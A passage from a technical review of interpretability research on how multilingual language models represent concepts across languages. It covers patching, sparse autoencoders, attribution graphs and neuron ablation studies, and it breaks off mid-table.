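This result has two possible explanations. The model may represent the concept of a book separately from any language and have one route from concepts to words for each output language. Or it may have a separate representation of the concept for each language, with a route from each language to every other. With ten languages, the first design needs 10 routes and the second needs 90. Both would produce "书", since in the second design the copied German state could activate the route from German to Chinese.

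To tell them apart, Dumas and colleagues averaged states. They took the same concept from five source prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as output languages. They then inserted the mean into a prompt for translating from French to Chinese. If each state is the sum of a concept part z_C and a language part zᵢ, the mean is

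(1/5) Σᵢ (z_C + zᵢ) = z_C + (1/5) Σᵢ zᵢ

Averaging activations across languages keeps a shared concept at full strength and blurs only the language parts. If each language instead represented "book" in its own direction, perpendicular to the others, there would be no shared part to preserve. The mean over five languages would contain five versions of the concept, each at a fifth of its normal strength, and no French version. Because the language parts would be blurred, nothing would clearly indicate which route the model should use.

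In 200 prompt pairs, the probability of the correct Chinese word didn't fall when the overwriting began at layers 0 to 15, and it was higher than with a state from a single language pair. Averaging over five different sets of German-to-Italian examples didn't produce this gain, so the improvement came from the variety of languages. Dumas and colleagues compare it to a majority vote, in which the languages whose examples yield the correct concept outweigh one whose examples don't. Averaging across language pairs also helped in five other models, including the largest Llama-2 and Aya-23-8B.

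One weakness is that Chinese was among the five input languages, so the mean included a state taken from the Chinese word itself. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *When Meanings Meet* by excluding English and both languages of the target prompt from the average. They used EuroLLM, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and still had 42 source language pairs for translation from French to English. They also scored complete words instead of first tokens, using 398 concepts. For most target pairs, patching was at least as accurate as ordinary translation.

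Körner and colleagues also tried source states from a task that only copies English words. When the output was Chinese or Russian, these worked no better than states averaged over other languages, and sometimes worse. This is hard to explain if the shared state is simply English, although the experiment used EuroLLM, which was trained on more balanced data than Llama-2.

Their manual analysis makes the improvement in translation look less impressive. French "avocat" can mean "avocado" or "attorney", and patching shifted the answer from "avocado" to "attorney", the answer in the word list. Spanish "mañana" shifted from "morning" to "tomorrow". Averaging removed an ambiguity that exists in only some of the languages, but did not necessarily make the model better at translation. This fits the majority-vote explanation. The argument against separate stores depends only on the mean remaining usable.

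### Grammatical features in Llama-3 and Aya

Books and lemons are easy cases because nearly every language has a noun for them, whereas grammar varies much more. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared representations of number, gender, tense and similar categories in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, using 23 languages.

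They used sparse autoencoders, which split a state into learned features:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ

Here x is the residual stream at one position, b is a constant vector, vᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its activation. Training forces most feature activations to be zero on any one token. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a plural noun, even when single neurons respond to unrelated things.

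To measure how much languages share features, Brinkmann and colleagues trained a probe for each grammatical category in each language. A probe is a simple classifier, here one that predicts the category from states at the middle layer. They then estimated each feature's influence on the probe by multiplying the slope of the probe's score by the change in the feature's activation between contrasting inputs. They took the 32 most influential features for each language and divided the number of features the languages shared by the number of distinct features in their combined sets. This overlap reached 50% for some categories. For two languages, a 50% overlap would mean sharing about 21 of the 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

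They next switched off every feature that was in the top set of at least two of the 23 languages. In Llama-3, this lowered the probes' average accuracy to 61%, close to chance. A feature shared by only two languages is barely multilingual, but switching off just the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered accuracy almost as much, to 64%. So a fairly small group of features carries most of the grammatical information that the probes use.

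But the probes are not part of the model, and some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on the text the model wrote. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also set single features to artificial values while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Changing one feature was often enough to change a grammatical category of the translation, such as tense, and seldom changed other categories. But some categories were hard to change, the values needed tuning for each concept and language, and extreme values sometimes produced nonsense. The autoencoders were trained mostly on English text. They reconstructed states from other languages well, but they may lack features for distinctions that English doesn't make, which would make the languages seem to share more than they do.

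### Translation vectors that work for other languages

A model can also represent what to do with a word. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced function vectors, compact representations of a task taken from a model's activations on a few examples. Adding the vector for "give the opposite" to an unrelated prompt can make the model produce an antonym. The vector triggers the procedure that finds the antonym rather than containing the antonym itself.

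Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, asked whether a vector for translation from English into one language also works for others. They began with prompts in which the example translations were in the wrong order. Into these prompts they patched each attention head's average output from correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that helped most:

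v = Σ āₖ, over the selected heads k

Vectors for French, German and Spanish were extracted from three models with two to three billion parameters and tested on 120 English words in ten languages. The correct translation moved up the model's ranking of possible next tokens in all ten, with the largest effects in the middle layers. When the prompt word was "fridge", the tokens that gained most in Gemma-2-2B included "refrigerador", "réfrigérateur", "Kühlschrank" and "冰箱". English "refrigerator" gained too, so the vector seems to encode something like "give an equivalent word" without specifying a language.

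Removing the vector's direction from the residual stream made translations rank lower in several languages, including some not used to extract the vector. Scores on other standard tests changed by at most three percentage points. However, the ranking measure can show a large gain without a change in the model's output. As Laiyk and colleagues point out, a word can climb from rank 10,000 to rank 5,000 and the model still won't write it. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models (2026)* reports similarly partial transfer on another task, where the vectors improved results from examples but didn't fully replace the examples.

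*Translation Heads* (Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger result with full sentences, separating the choice of output language from the preservation of meaning. One set of faulty prompts gave correct translations in a mixture of languages, and another gave sentences in the right language with the wrong meaning. Patching heads into the two sets identified language heads and meaning heads. The top 5% of each group had an overlap of only 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and both groups stayed largely the same across 20 translation directions.

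Lasnier and colleagues then gave Gemma-3-12B a sentence with no instruction and added the average outputs of about 1% of the heads from each group. The model translated about as well as it did when instructed to. The meaning vectors could come from a different translation direction with little loss of quality, except in directions involving languages such as Wolof, which the model handles poorly. The language vectors had to match the target language. When they switched off 1% of the language heads, translations from English no longer stayed in the target language, but translations into English still came out in English, so the model evidently needs these heads to write in a language other than its default, English.

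### Isolating the language component

If the concept stays the same when the language changes, it should also be possible to identify the part of the state that specifies the language. Most features that are always active on French text respond to punctuation, spacing and other things found in any text. *LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) filters these out by running the model on 100 sentences in a language and on 100 sequences of random tokens, then keeping the features that are active in every sentence but not in every random sequence.

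In Llama 3.1 8B, the filter typically left fewer than five features per language at the layer examined. Each language's strongest feature was barely active on the other languages tested. The exception was English, whose strongest feature was barely active even on English text. Wong and colleagues then removed each language's top two features, one layer at a time. Prediction error rose substantially in that language and hardly at all in the others, and the effects were generally largest in the later layers. English was again the exception, with almost no change. Wong and colleagues suggest that English is entangled with general concepts. The filter may also contribute to the English results, because random sequences drawn from the model's vocabulary contain many English fragments, which could cause the filter to discard English features.

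The features can also steer the output language. Wong and colleagues asked models to translate an English sentence into "a target language" without naming one, and added the features for the language they wanted. They multiplied the share of outputs in that language by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for similarity to a reference translation. Averaged over three models and twelve languages, the result was 1.6 without steering, 21.8 with it and 30.8 when the prompt named the language. On a task that required answers in another language to questions about an English passage, steering did better than naming the language, averaging 19.4 against 10.8.

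So a few features can control the output language while preserving a fair amount of the meaning. The input-domain criterion would easily find such a group, but the group is more like a label for French than a module that processes French. The filter also selects only features that are active in every sentence, so it would miss a feature for a French verb ending that occurs in half of them.

### Shared states and shared computation

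These experiments establish a shared representation: the same vector can stand for a concept in several languages, and later layers can use it whichever language it came from. A shared computation requires more, namely that the same weights process the vector in each language. Like the logit lens, patching a whole state can't establish this, as two imaginary neurons illustrate:

French neuron: max(0, c + f − 1)

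German neuron: max(0, c + g − 1)

Let c be 1 when the state contains the concept "difficult", f be 1 when the text is French, and g be 1 when it is German, with each being 0 otherwise. When c is 1, the French neuron's activation on French text is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and the German neuron's is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. On German text the values are swapped. Suppose both neurons add the same vector, the concept "easy", to the residual stream. If an experimenter copies c from a German run into a French one, the French neuron responds and the model writes "facile". Copying in the average of c over many languages gives the same result. The patching experiments would all succeed even though the two languages share no neuron for finding opposites. The input-domain criterion would correctly identify a French and a German module in the middle layers.

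The results on attention heads partly close this gap, because a head is a fixed set of weights. Laiyk and colleagues found that, of the ten most important heads for each translation direction, between six and eight were the same in every direction, depending on the model. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identified heads that copy a word's meaning and others that copy its exact tokens. Patching the meaning heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one changed the concept but not the output language. Switching off the meaning heads in the smallest Llama-2 impaired performance on translation, synonyms and antonyms but not on word-for-word copying. These heads meet the subtask criterion because they are grouped by what they do.

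Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, tested heads in six models on verb endings in 29 languages. Their prompts asked for the present tense of a verb and differed only in the pronoun, such as "I" or "she". For each language, they mapped how much patching each head restored the correct form, and they correlated the maps across languages. Languages that change the verb to match its subject had similar maps, which resembled those of languages without such changes much less. The English map became more similar to those of the first group in the third person singular, where English does change the verb ("she walks"). The heads used for English therefore depended partly on whether the verb had to change, and not only on the language.

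However, Gidi and colleagues describe the sharing as partial, and their prompts resemble grammar exercises more than ordinary sentences. They also didn't test the feed-forward blocks, where the two imaginary neurons would be. Attention heads mostly move information between positions, so the same heads could send the subject of a French and a German sentence to completely different neurons. Feature swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku and neuron ablations test the feed-forward computation more closely.

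## Tracing circuits with attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps which features influenced other features and the output while a model processed one prompt. A researcher can draw graphs for the same question in several languages and compare them feature by feature. This comes closer to showing whether French and German text pass through the same feed-forward units, which patching a whole state can't show.

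Individual neurons often represent a mixture of concepts, perhaps because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Most of this research therefore replaces neurons with learned features before building the attribution graph, so any conclusion about shared features depends on how faithfully those features reproduce the original model's computation.

### Transcoders and the replacement model

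Whereas a sparse autoencoder splits up a state, a transcoder learns to imitate a feed-forward block: it receives the block's input and predicts the block's output, using many more units than the block has neurons but activating only a few at a time. In 2024, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders as a way to find circuits, meaning small sets of connected parts that produce a particular behaviour. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the output of that layer's block and of every later one:

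f(k) = JumpReLU(E(k) x(k))

m̂(l) = D(1→l) f(1) + D(2→l) f(2) + … + D(l→l) f(l)

Here x(k) is the residual stream at layer k, E(k) holds the features' input weights and f(k) lists their activations. JumpReLU keeps values above a feature's threshold and sets lower values to zero. The matrices D hold the output weights, and m̂(l) is the prediction of what the feed-forward block in layer l adds to the stream. Training reduces the gap between this prediction and the block's true output while penalising feature activity.

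Cross-layer features make the maps simpler. If a model strengthens the same information over five layers, a single feature can account for all five contributions. But one feature can also stand in for a real chain of several steps, which makes the computation look shallower than it is.

The replacement model uses the features in place of all the feed-forward neurons and keeps the original model's attention mechanism. In a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test excluded easy tokens, since it included only those that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.

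### From one prompt to a graph

The replacement model agrees with the original model in only half of cases, which is too few to rely on it to explain a particular answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which adds back whatever the features failed to reproduce. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. Error nodes are uninterpretable, and the graph does not show what caused them, but their size indicates how much of the computation the features miss.

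The local model also freezes each attention head's attention pattern and the normalisation scaling at their values from the original run. Its construction then guarantees that its output on the prompt exactly matches the original model's, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

Freezing these steps makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear. The influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is

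A(s→t) = fₛ · w(s→t)

where fₛ is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the total weight of the direct paths between them. Adding up all the influences on a target gives its input, which JumpReLU then compares with the threshold.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for writing the French word "grand" has a threshold of 1.5. A multilingual feature for "large", with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5, contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. A feature for French quotation marks contributes 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and an error node contributes 0.2. The sum is 2.0, which exceeds the threshold, so the "grand" feature becomes active. On an English prompt the quotation-mark feature is inactive and the sum is 1.2, so the "grand" feature stays inactive and doesn't promote the word. The graph for the French prompt would show the multilingual feature and the quotation-mark feature jointly activating the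 "grand" feature.

Real graphs are far larger. About a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. With the default settings, it cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

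Researchers then group related features by hand into supernodes. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model has to form an acronym from a name that includes the word "Digital". Three features respond to that word in different forms and contexts. The researchers put them into one supernode because only the word's first letter, D, matters for this prompt.

This step matters for defining modules because a supernode can be defined by either the input-domain criterion or the subtask criterion. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes group features by the contexts that activate them, sometimes by their effects on the output and sometimes by their connections, depending on the claim they want to make. They also tried clustering features automatically, based on the features' output vectors or on the connections in the graph, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed. Each supernode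 is also specific to one prompt, so the three features might belong in separate groups on a prompt about the meaning of "digital".

The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress or activate groups of features in the original and check whether the output changes as expected.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one case study, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic asked whether a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" run in parallel or whether the languages share a core. Parallel versions would be the modules one would expect under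 the input-domain criterion.

The three graphs had nearly the same structure. Early features on the word for "small" represent its size-related meaning. In the middle layers, features at the last token represent the request for an antonym. Both lead to features that promote the idea of "large" in many languages. Other early features track the language of the prompt, using cues such as the style of the opening quotation mark. Together with the features for "large", they activate a language-specific output feature, such as one for writing "big" in Chinese. The French graph has an extra early step because "contraire" spans several tokens, which the model has to combine before the antonym features can respond to the word.

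This resembles the imaginary six-unit network, with its detectors, operations and writers. In that network, neither activations nor ablations could distinguish the English detector from the English writer. The graph can distinguish them because the detectors are in early layers, the writers are in late ones, and a path leads from the detectors to the writers.

How much the languages share depends on what counts as sharing. Of the 27 features in the multilingual supernodes, 20 (74%) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) were influential enough to survive pruning in all three graphs. The first figure is based on activation, as the input-domain criterion requires, and the second on influence over the answer, which is closer to the subtask criterion. The subtask criterion shows less sharing here, although one might expect it to show more. The pruning threshold exaggerates the difference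 somewhat, because a feature just below it in one language counts as absent there. The researchers had also already placed these features in multilingual groups, so neither figure gives the shared proportion of the whole circuit.

The graphs also leave out the central step, because the method holds attention fixed and the antonym features seem to turn "small" into "large" mainly by changing where attention heads attend. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a kind of counterexample to their approach. The graphs show features before and after the step, but only interventions can provide evidence that the antonym features control it.

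### Swapping the operation, the word and the language

Lindsey and colleagues intervened on each of the three parts separately.

| Part replaced | Where its features are | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation (antonym) | middle layers, last token | synonym features from an English prompt | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Word operated on ("small") | early layers, on that word | heat-related features of "hot" from an English prompt | an antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
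| Language | first few layers, last token | language features for another language | the antonym of "small" in the new language |

The first two swaps are the stronger evidence for shared computation. The replacement features came from English prompts, yet the French and Chinese answers changed appropriately and stayed in those languages. If French had its own mechanism for antonyms, suppressing the features found in English would not disable it, and it would be unclear how English synonym features could produce a French synonym.

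However, the synonym swap required large activations. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the antonym features and set the synonym features to six times their activation on an ordinary synonym prompt, though about four times was enough to change the answer. Such high activations were probably needed because the chosen features carry only part of the instruction, so they have to outweigh whatever else in the model still promotes an antonym. They may also push the model into states that it never reaches on ordinary text. But the swap took effect at a similar strength in English, French and Chinese. If these were English features that were only weakly involved in processing other languages, French and Chinese should have needed a different strength.

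The synonym and antonym features also show a problem for automatic clustering. They have opposite effects on the answer, but their input vectors all point in broadly similar directions, and their output vectors are at most slightly opposed. An algorithm that compared these vectors could easily put both operations into one module. That module might make sense as a group of features for relations between word meanings, but removing it would disable both operations.

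### English as the default output

In this circuit, the multilingual features for "large" often have stronger direct connections to the English words "large" and "big" than to their equivalents in other languages. Those languages depend more on intermediate features that promote a particular word in a particular language.

The features for English quotation marks promote the English answer mainly by suppressing other features that would lower its score. Their direct effect on the answer is weak and mixed. One of the suppressed features promotes the word for "large" in Romance languages such as French and lowers its score in other languages, especially English. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku's representation is multilingual and that English is its default output, a middle position in the debate over whether models think in English.

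If this is right, the input-domain criterion will find a recognisable group of parts for a language that needs explicit signals to the output layers, but a much smaller group for the default language. That would help explain why removing the English features that Wong and colleagues found had almost no effect on English text. A researcher who used module size to measure a language's importance could rank the model's strongest language last.

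### Feature overlap on translated paragraphs

Three short prompts are a narrow basis for a claim about a whole model. Lindsey and colleagues therefore took paragraphs on a wide range of topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each pair of languages and each layer, they computed the intersection over union:

overlap = features active in both versions / features active in at least one

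If 100 features are active on the English paragraph, 80 on the French one and 60 on both, the union is 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 and the overlap is 60/120 = 0.5. Some overlap doesn't come from shared meaning, since features for commas or formal prose are active on almost any paragraph. As a baseline, the researchers computed the same ratio for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

Features near the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to a language, and features in the middle were much more often shared. Haiku also had more overlap between languages than a smaller model, and the difference was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, which don't share an alphabet. This matters because English and French translations have names and many word fragments in common, which could raise their overlap without any shared meaning. A comparison of two models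 is weak evidence that scale generally increases overlap.

The overlap test covers many topics but establishes only that the same features are active. The swaps also show what some of those features do, but only on a handful of prompts, so neither method is sufficient alone.

A case from the same study suggests that the pattern extends beyond languages. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one feature responds to a number ending in 6 paired with one ending in 9, and promotes an answer ending in 5. The same feature is active in tables of astronomical measurements, where the model predicts the minute when an observation ends, and in academic citations. For volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, the model predicts the publication year 1995, which is the sum of 36 and 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year became 1998. Defining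 modules by kind of text would mean assigning this feature to arithmetic, astronomy and bibliography, even though it performs the same addition in all three.

### From features back to neurons

Shared features don't guarantee shared neurons. The imaginary French and German neurons described earlier respond to "difficult" in their own language and write the same vector, "easy". A transcoder has to reproduce that vector using a limited number of features. It could use one feature for "difficult" in any language, which would predict the block's output as well as two separate features would. The graph would then show one shared feature where the model has two separate neurons. Nothing in the training objective prevents this, so overlap between features may overstate overlap between the model's parts.

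Researchers from several organisations have replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs, according to Neuronpedia, but replications that use transcoders have the same weakness. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoided it in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by tracing circuits through the neurons themselves, which requires no transcoder and therefore produces no error nodes. They estimated a neuron's contribution to an answer by multiplying its activation by the slope of the output scores with respect to that activation, treating the non-linear steps as fixed. On a standard test of subject–verb agreement, circuits of about 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly.

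They then repeated the antonym study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 54 prompts, each asking for the opposite of one of six words ("big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold") in one of nine languages. They scored each neuron on how well its contribution separated prompts with a given label from the rest. The score is the probability that the contribution is larger on a random prompt with the label than on a random prompt without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

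| What the neurons track | How many | Depth | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the prompt | hundreds | throughout, with a large peak in the final layers | last layer: supplies 24% of the output score on Hindi prompts, 0% on others |
| Concept, such as "hot" | tens | early and middle layers | layer 16: 1.7% on "hot" prompts, 0% on others |
| Attribute, such as temperature | tens | middle layers only | layer 14: 1.0% on temperature prompts, 0% on others |

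All three example neurons had a score of 1. For the temperature neuron, this means it contributed more to each of the 18 prompts about "hot" and "cold", in all nine languages, than to any of the other 36 prompts. Separate neurons for each language could not produce this result, so it is better evidence of shared feed-forward computation than the overlap between transcoder features, at least for the step that identifies the relevant scale.

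The replication is incomplete for the operation itself. Arora and colleagues found no neuron that represents "antonym" on every prompt, although a similar search on questions about state capitals had found a neuron for naming a capital. The operation might be spread over many neurons, or attention might perform most of it, as the Haiku graphs suggest. They also found no single neuron that controls the output language, and they reported no swaps for the antonym task. Some of the neurons labelled as language neurons may have passed the 0.9 threshold by chance, because there were only six prompts per language. The depths are still close to those Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model with different units.

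### Models trained on chosen mixtures

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own models so that they knew exactly which languages were in the training data. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of the text, and the rest was split equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They trained another model without any English. The larger models had 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. They trained the transcoders on equal amounts of each language, whereas Brinkmann and colleagues used autoencoders trained mostly on English.

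They measured how multilingual a feature is by the entropy of its activity across languages:

H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ / log 5

Here pₗ is language l's share of the text sequences on which the feature is active. A feature active in only one language has H = 0, one equally active in two has H ≈ 0.43, and one equally active in all five has H = 1. In the 12-layer models, the average was low in the early layers, highest around the middle and lower again towards the output. This pattern varied little with the mixture and also appeared in the model without English. In models with only four layers, all layers had similar values. Models may need a minimum depth to develop language-specific ends and a shared middle.

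Sharing sometimes breaks down in the same models. When asked for the opposite of "men", the models often succeeded in English and failed in Arabic. In successful cases, the graph contained a multilingual cluster of features related to men and women. In Arabic, this cluster was missing from the graphs of the models trained on 90% and 70% English, but it appeared in those trained on 50% English or less. Without it, a competing cluster that copies the word "men" from the prompt could determine the answer.

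Harrasse and colleagues added the missing cluster's output vectors to the residual stream and weakened the copying cluster. In every failed example they reported, the model then gave the correct answer. This shows that the later layers can use the shared cluster to produce an Arabic word. It is weaker evidence that the cluster's absence caused the failures, because they searched a wide range of strengths for one that worked. Also, adding a vector that promotes "women" should make "women" more likely whatever caused the original error.

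Arabic also had a tokenization problem. Although the tokenizer had been trained on equal amounts of each language, 89% of its Arabic tokens were fragments without meaning of their own, compared with 58% for English. The first few layers had to reassemble these fragments into words before any further processing, and the connections from Arabic tokens to the relevant clusters were weaker. When asked in Arabic for the category of a list of sports, even the model trained on equal shares of all five languages failed. Here too, strengthening the relevant cluster produced the right answer.

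These failures show that the inputs that activate a part can differ from the inputs it could serve, a difference the input-domain criterion ignores. Judged by its activations in the 90% model, the cluster for men and women is not an Arabic part, but the model can use it for Arabic once something activates it. Someone who mapped modules by activations would mistake the model's failure to activate the cluster for a limit on which inputs the cluster can serve.

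Harrasse and colleagues could also change the output language by switching off one language's features in the late layers and adding another's. This moved the intended word far up the model's ranking of possible outputs, but moving it to first place usually took further adjustments. These features are few and active very often, some on more than half of the tokens in their language. Dominant languages had fewer of them, which fits the idea that English is the default output.

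### Attention heads and multi-step facts

A model may also activate the wrong shared part. *Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang et al., 2026) examined questions that require two or more facts, such as the capital of the actor Anna Faris's country of citizenship. Qwen2.5-7B answered "Washington" in English, but in Italian its intermediate step was Canada and it answered "Toronto".

They used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of patching each component without running separate experiments. They made these estimates with the slope-times-change calculation that Brinkmann and colleagues used, applying it to a successful and an unsuccessful run. Unlike Lindsey and colleagues, they also traced what determines where attention heads attend.

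Many of the neurons that mattered for a fact were shared across languages, including one for the United States and one for Washington. The circuits contained these shared neurons, concentrated in the deeper layers, alongside neurons specific to each language. Seven of the ten most important attention heads were also the same in English, Chinese, Japanese and Arabic. In the Italian example, the same head that attended to information about America in English attended to information about Canada. When Sun and colleagues amplified the America neurons tenfold and suppressed the Canada neurons, the model answered "Washington" in Italian too.

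They conclude that the model has the knowledge but fails to retrieve it in some languages. This explains the cases in which the model answers correctly in English but not in another language. However, the unmodified model was usually wrong in English too, answering only 23% of their test questions correctly, compared with 20% in Italian.

Sun and colleagues also tested this by training only the 40 most important heads on Japanese examples. Accuracy in Japanese rose from 10% to 20%, and average accuracy over eight languages rose from 15.3% to 18.6%, with gains in every language, as one would expect if the languages use the same heads to retrieve facts. But training the 100 lowest-ranked heads instead raised the average to 17.6%, so most of the improvement did not depend on training the heads identified by the circuit analysis.

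The same head can work well in one language and badly in another, which matters for drawing module boundaries. A fact-retrieval module would have to include such heads because of their function, even though a researcher testing the module only in Italian might not recognise it.

### Prompts on which languages share less

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they acknowledge that the published cases, which are the successes, are a biased sample. This bias could easily make sharing across languages look more common than it is, because a few reusable features produce a clean graph, while many small, language-specific adjustments may produce one that nobody can interpret. The overlap test on translated paragraphs is less exposed to this bias because it doesn't require an interpretable graph.

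Antonyms are also a favourable choice, since "small" has an opposite in every language tested. Harrasse and colleagues studied prompts where the next word is a preposition, such as "It was a piece" in English and "J'ai bu une tasse" ("I drank a cup") in French. The circuits for these words were largely language-specific, unlike the multilingual clusters they found for words like "seasons". Schut and colleagues had seen a similar contrast with the logit lens.

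Differences in grammar explain why this should happen. *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared circuits for English and Chinese and found that the languages share them only where their grammar matches. For example, English marks the past tense on the verb, but Chinese doesn't. A part that adds the English ending has no function on Chinese text, so it is an English part by the input-domain criterion and a past-tense part by the subtask criterion. On text in these two languages, both criteria select the same part, as they do for chess.

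## Removing neurons and swapping layers in dense models

If some parts of a model serve only English grammar, removing them should leave its Chinese intact. Most searches for such parts have used dense models, in which every part is available to every token, so any division between languages must come from training. Ablations in these models provide the strongest case for single-language modules.

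### Neurons that prefer one language

*Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced the selection method that most later work uses or criticises. Tang and colleagues ran Wikipedia text in seven languages through Llama-2 and recorded how often each feed-forward neuron activated above zero. From these rates they computed each neuron's entropy across languages, much as Harrasse and colleagues later did for features. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, ignoring those that were not often active in any language.

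A neuron that is active on 60% of French tokens, 60% of Spanish tokens and nothing else may have low enough entropy to be selected. It would then count as specific to both languages, a problem that *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out. The method also selects a fixed share of neurons, so it would return some "language-specific" neurons from any network. The evidence for specialization is therefore where these neurons are and what happens when they are removed, not the fact that the method finds them.

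In the largest Llama-2, the method selected about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons. The second layer had about 7,000 of them, roughly a quarter of all its neurons. Layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, or a third of one percent, and each of the last four layers had over 1,000. This fits the logit lens picture of language-specific processing at both ends of the model and little in between. The method selected only 836 neurons for English, but about 5,000 or 6,000 for every other language.

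### What the model loses without them

When Tang and colleagues set a language's neurons to zero, prediction error rose mainly in that language. They also had GPT-4 rate the largest model's answers to open-ended questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The table shows some of the scores.

| Neurons switched off | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 2.86 |
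| random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 3.53 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 3.64 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 3.01 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 3.14 | 2.56 |
| Vietnamese | 3.93 | 3.19 | 2.49 | 2.74 | 2.74 |

Removing a language's neurons always lowers performance in that language, but sometimes lowers it in others too. French and Spanish scores fall together, as one might expect of related languages. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowers the Spanish score by 1.02 points and the Vietnamese score by only 0.96, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these neurons form a Vietnamese module.

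One example also suggests what these neurons do. The model without its Chinese neurons was asked in Simplified Chinese to describe reaching the summit of Everest, and it replied in a mix of Traditional characters and English phrases. It still wrote that it was a climber on the summit and felt excited. So the model could understand the question and form an answer but could no longer write it properly in Simplified Chinese, which means the removed neurons had acted like a writer in the six-unit network.

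Llama-2 often answers non-English questions in English, but activating the neurons for the question's language can correct this. When Tang and colleagues raised those neurons to their average activation for that language, the share of answers in the right language rose from 40% to 99% for Indonesian and from 79% to 100% for Japanese.

Armstrong and colleagues found the clearest separation between languages. In their damage matrices, removing a language's neurons had a large effect on text in that language and almost none on other text. In the most extreme case, Chinese in Mistral-7B, removing 2% of the neurons raised the error on Chinese by 8.58 nats more than random removal did, so the probability of the correct token fell by a further factor of about 5,000. The error on English rose by 0.013 nats.

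As a control, Armstrong and colleagues applied the same procedure to four groups of academic subjects, such as biomedicine and the humanities, all in English. No neuron in any of the three models had more than 60% of its activation in one subject group, and removing a group's top neurons didn't selectively harm performance on that group. Yet a simple classifier could identify the subject from the model's activations over 85% of the time. They conclude that modules form where the training data differ at the level of tokens. If so, the input-domain criterion works better for languages than for subjects, at least outside the shared middle layers.

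The other argument for separate modules, that the languages' neuron sets barely overlap, is weaker. The sets for academic subjects had at most 1.6% of their neurons in common, and they were not modules. Ranking neurons by the share of their activation in each domain makes low overlap likely, because a neuron can't have most of its activation in two domains.

Neurons selective for Chinese may also affect performance in other languages. Removing them from Llama-3.2-3B lowered accuracy on English mathematics problems by 10 percentage points more than removing random neurons did. The test had only 150 problems, so the difference amounts to 15 answers, and the effect was close to zero in the other two models. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that Llama-3.2-3B's Chinese training text contained mathematics, but they do not show this.

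### Disagreements about selection

In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) argue that the entropy method finds neurons that respond to a language without being necessary for it. Their alternative passes the model's output score backwards through the layers, dividing it among the neurons that contributed. They then select neurons whose contributions in one language are concentrated in a few very large values. The table gives the accuracy of the smallest Llama-2 on three multiple-choice tests after they switched off neurons selected for Vietnamese.

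| Neurons switched off | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| random | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |
| selected by entropy | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
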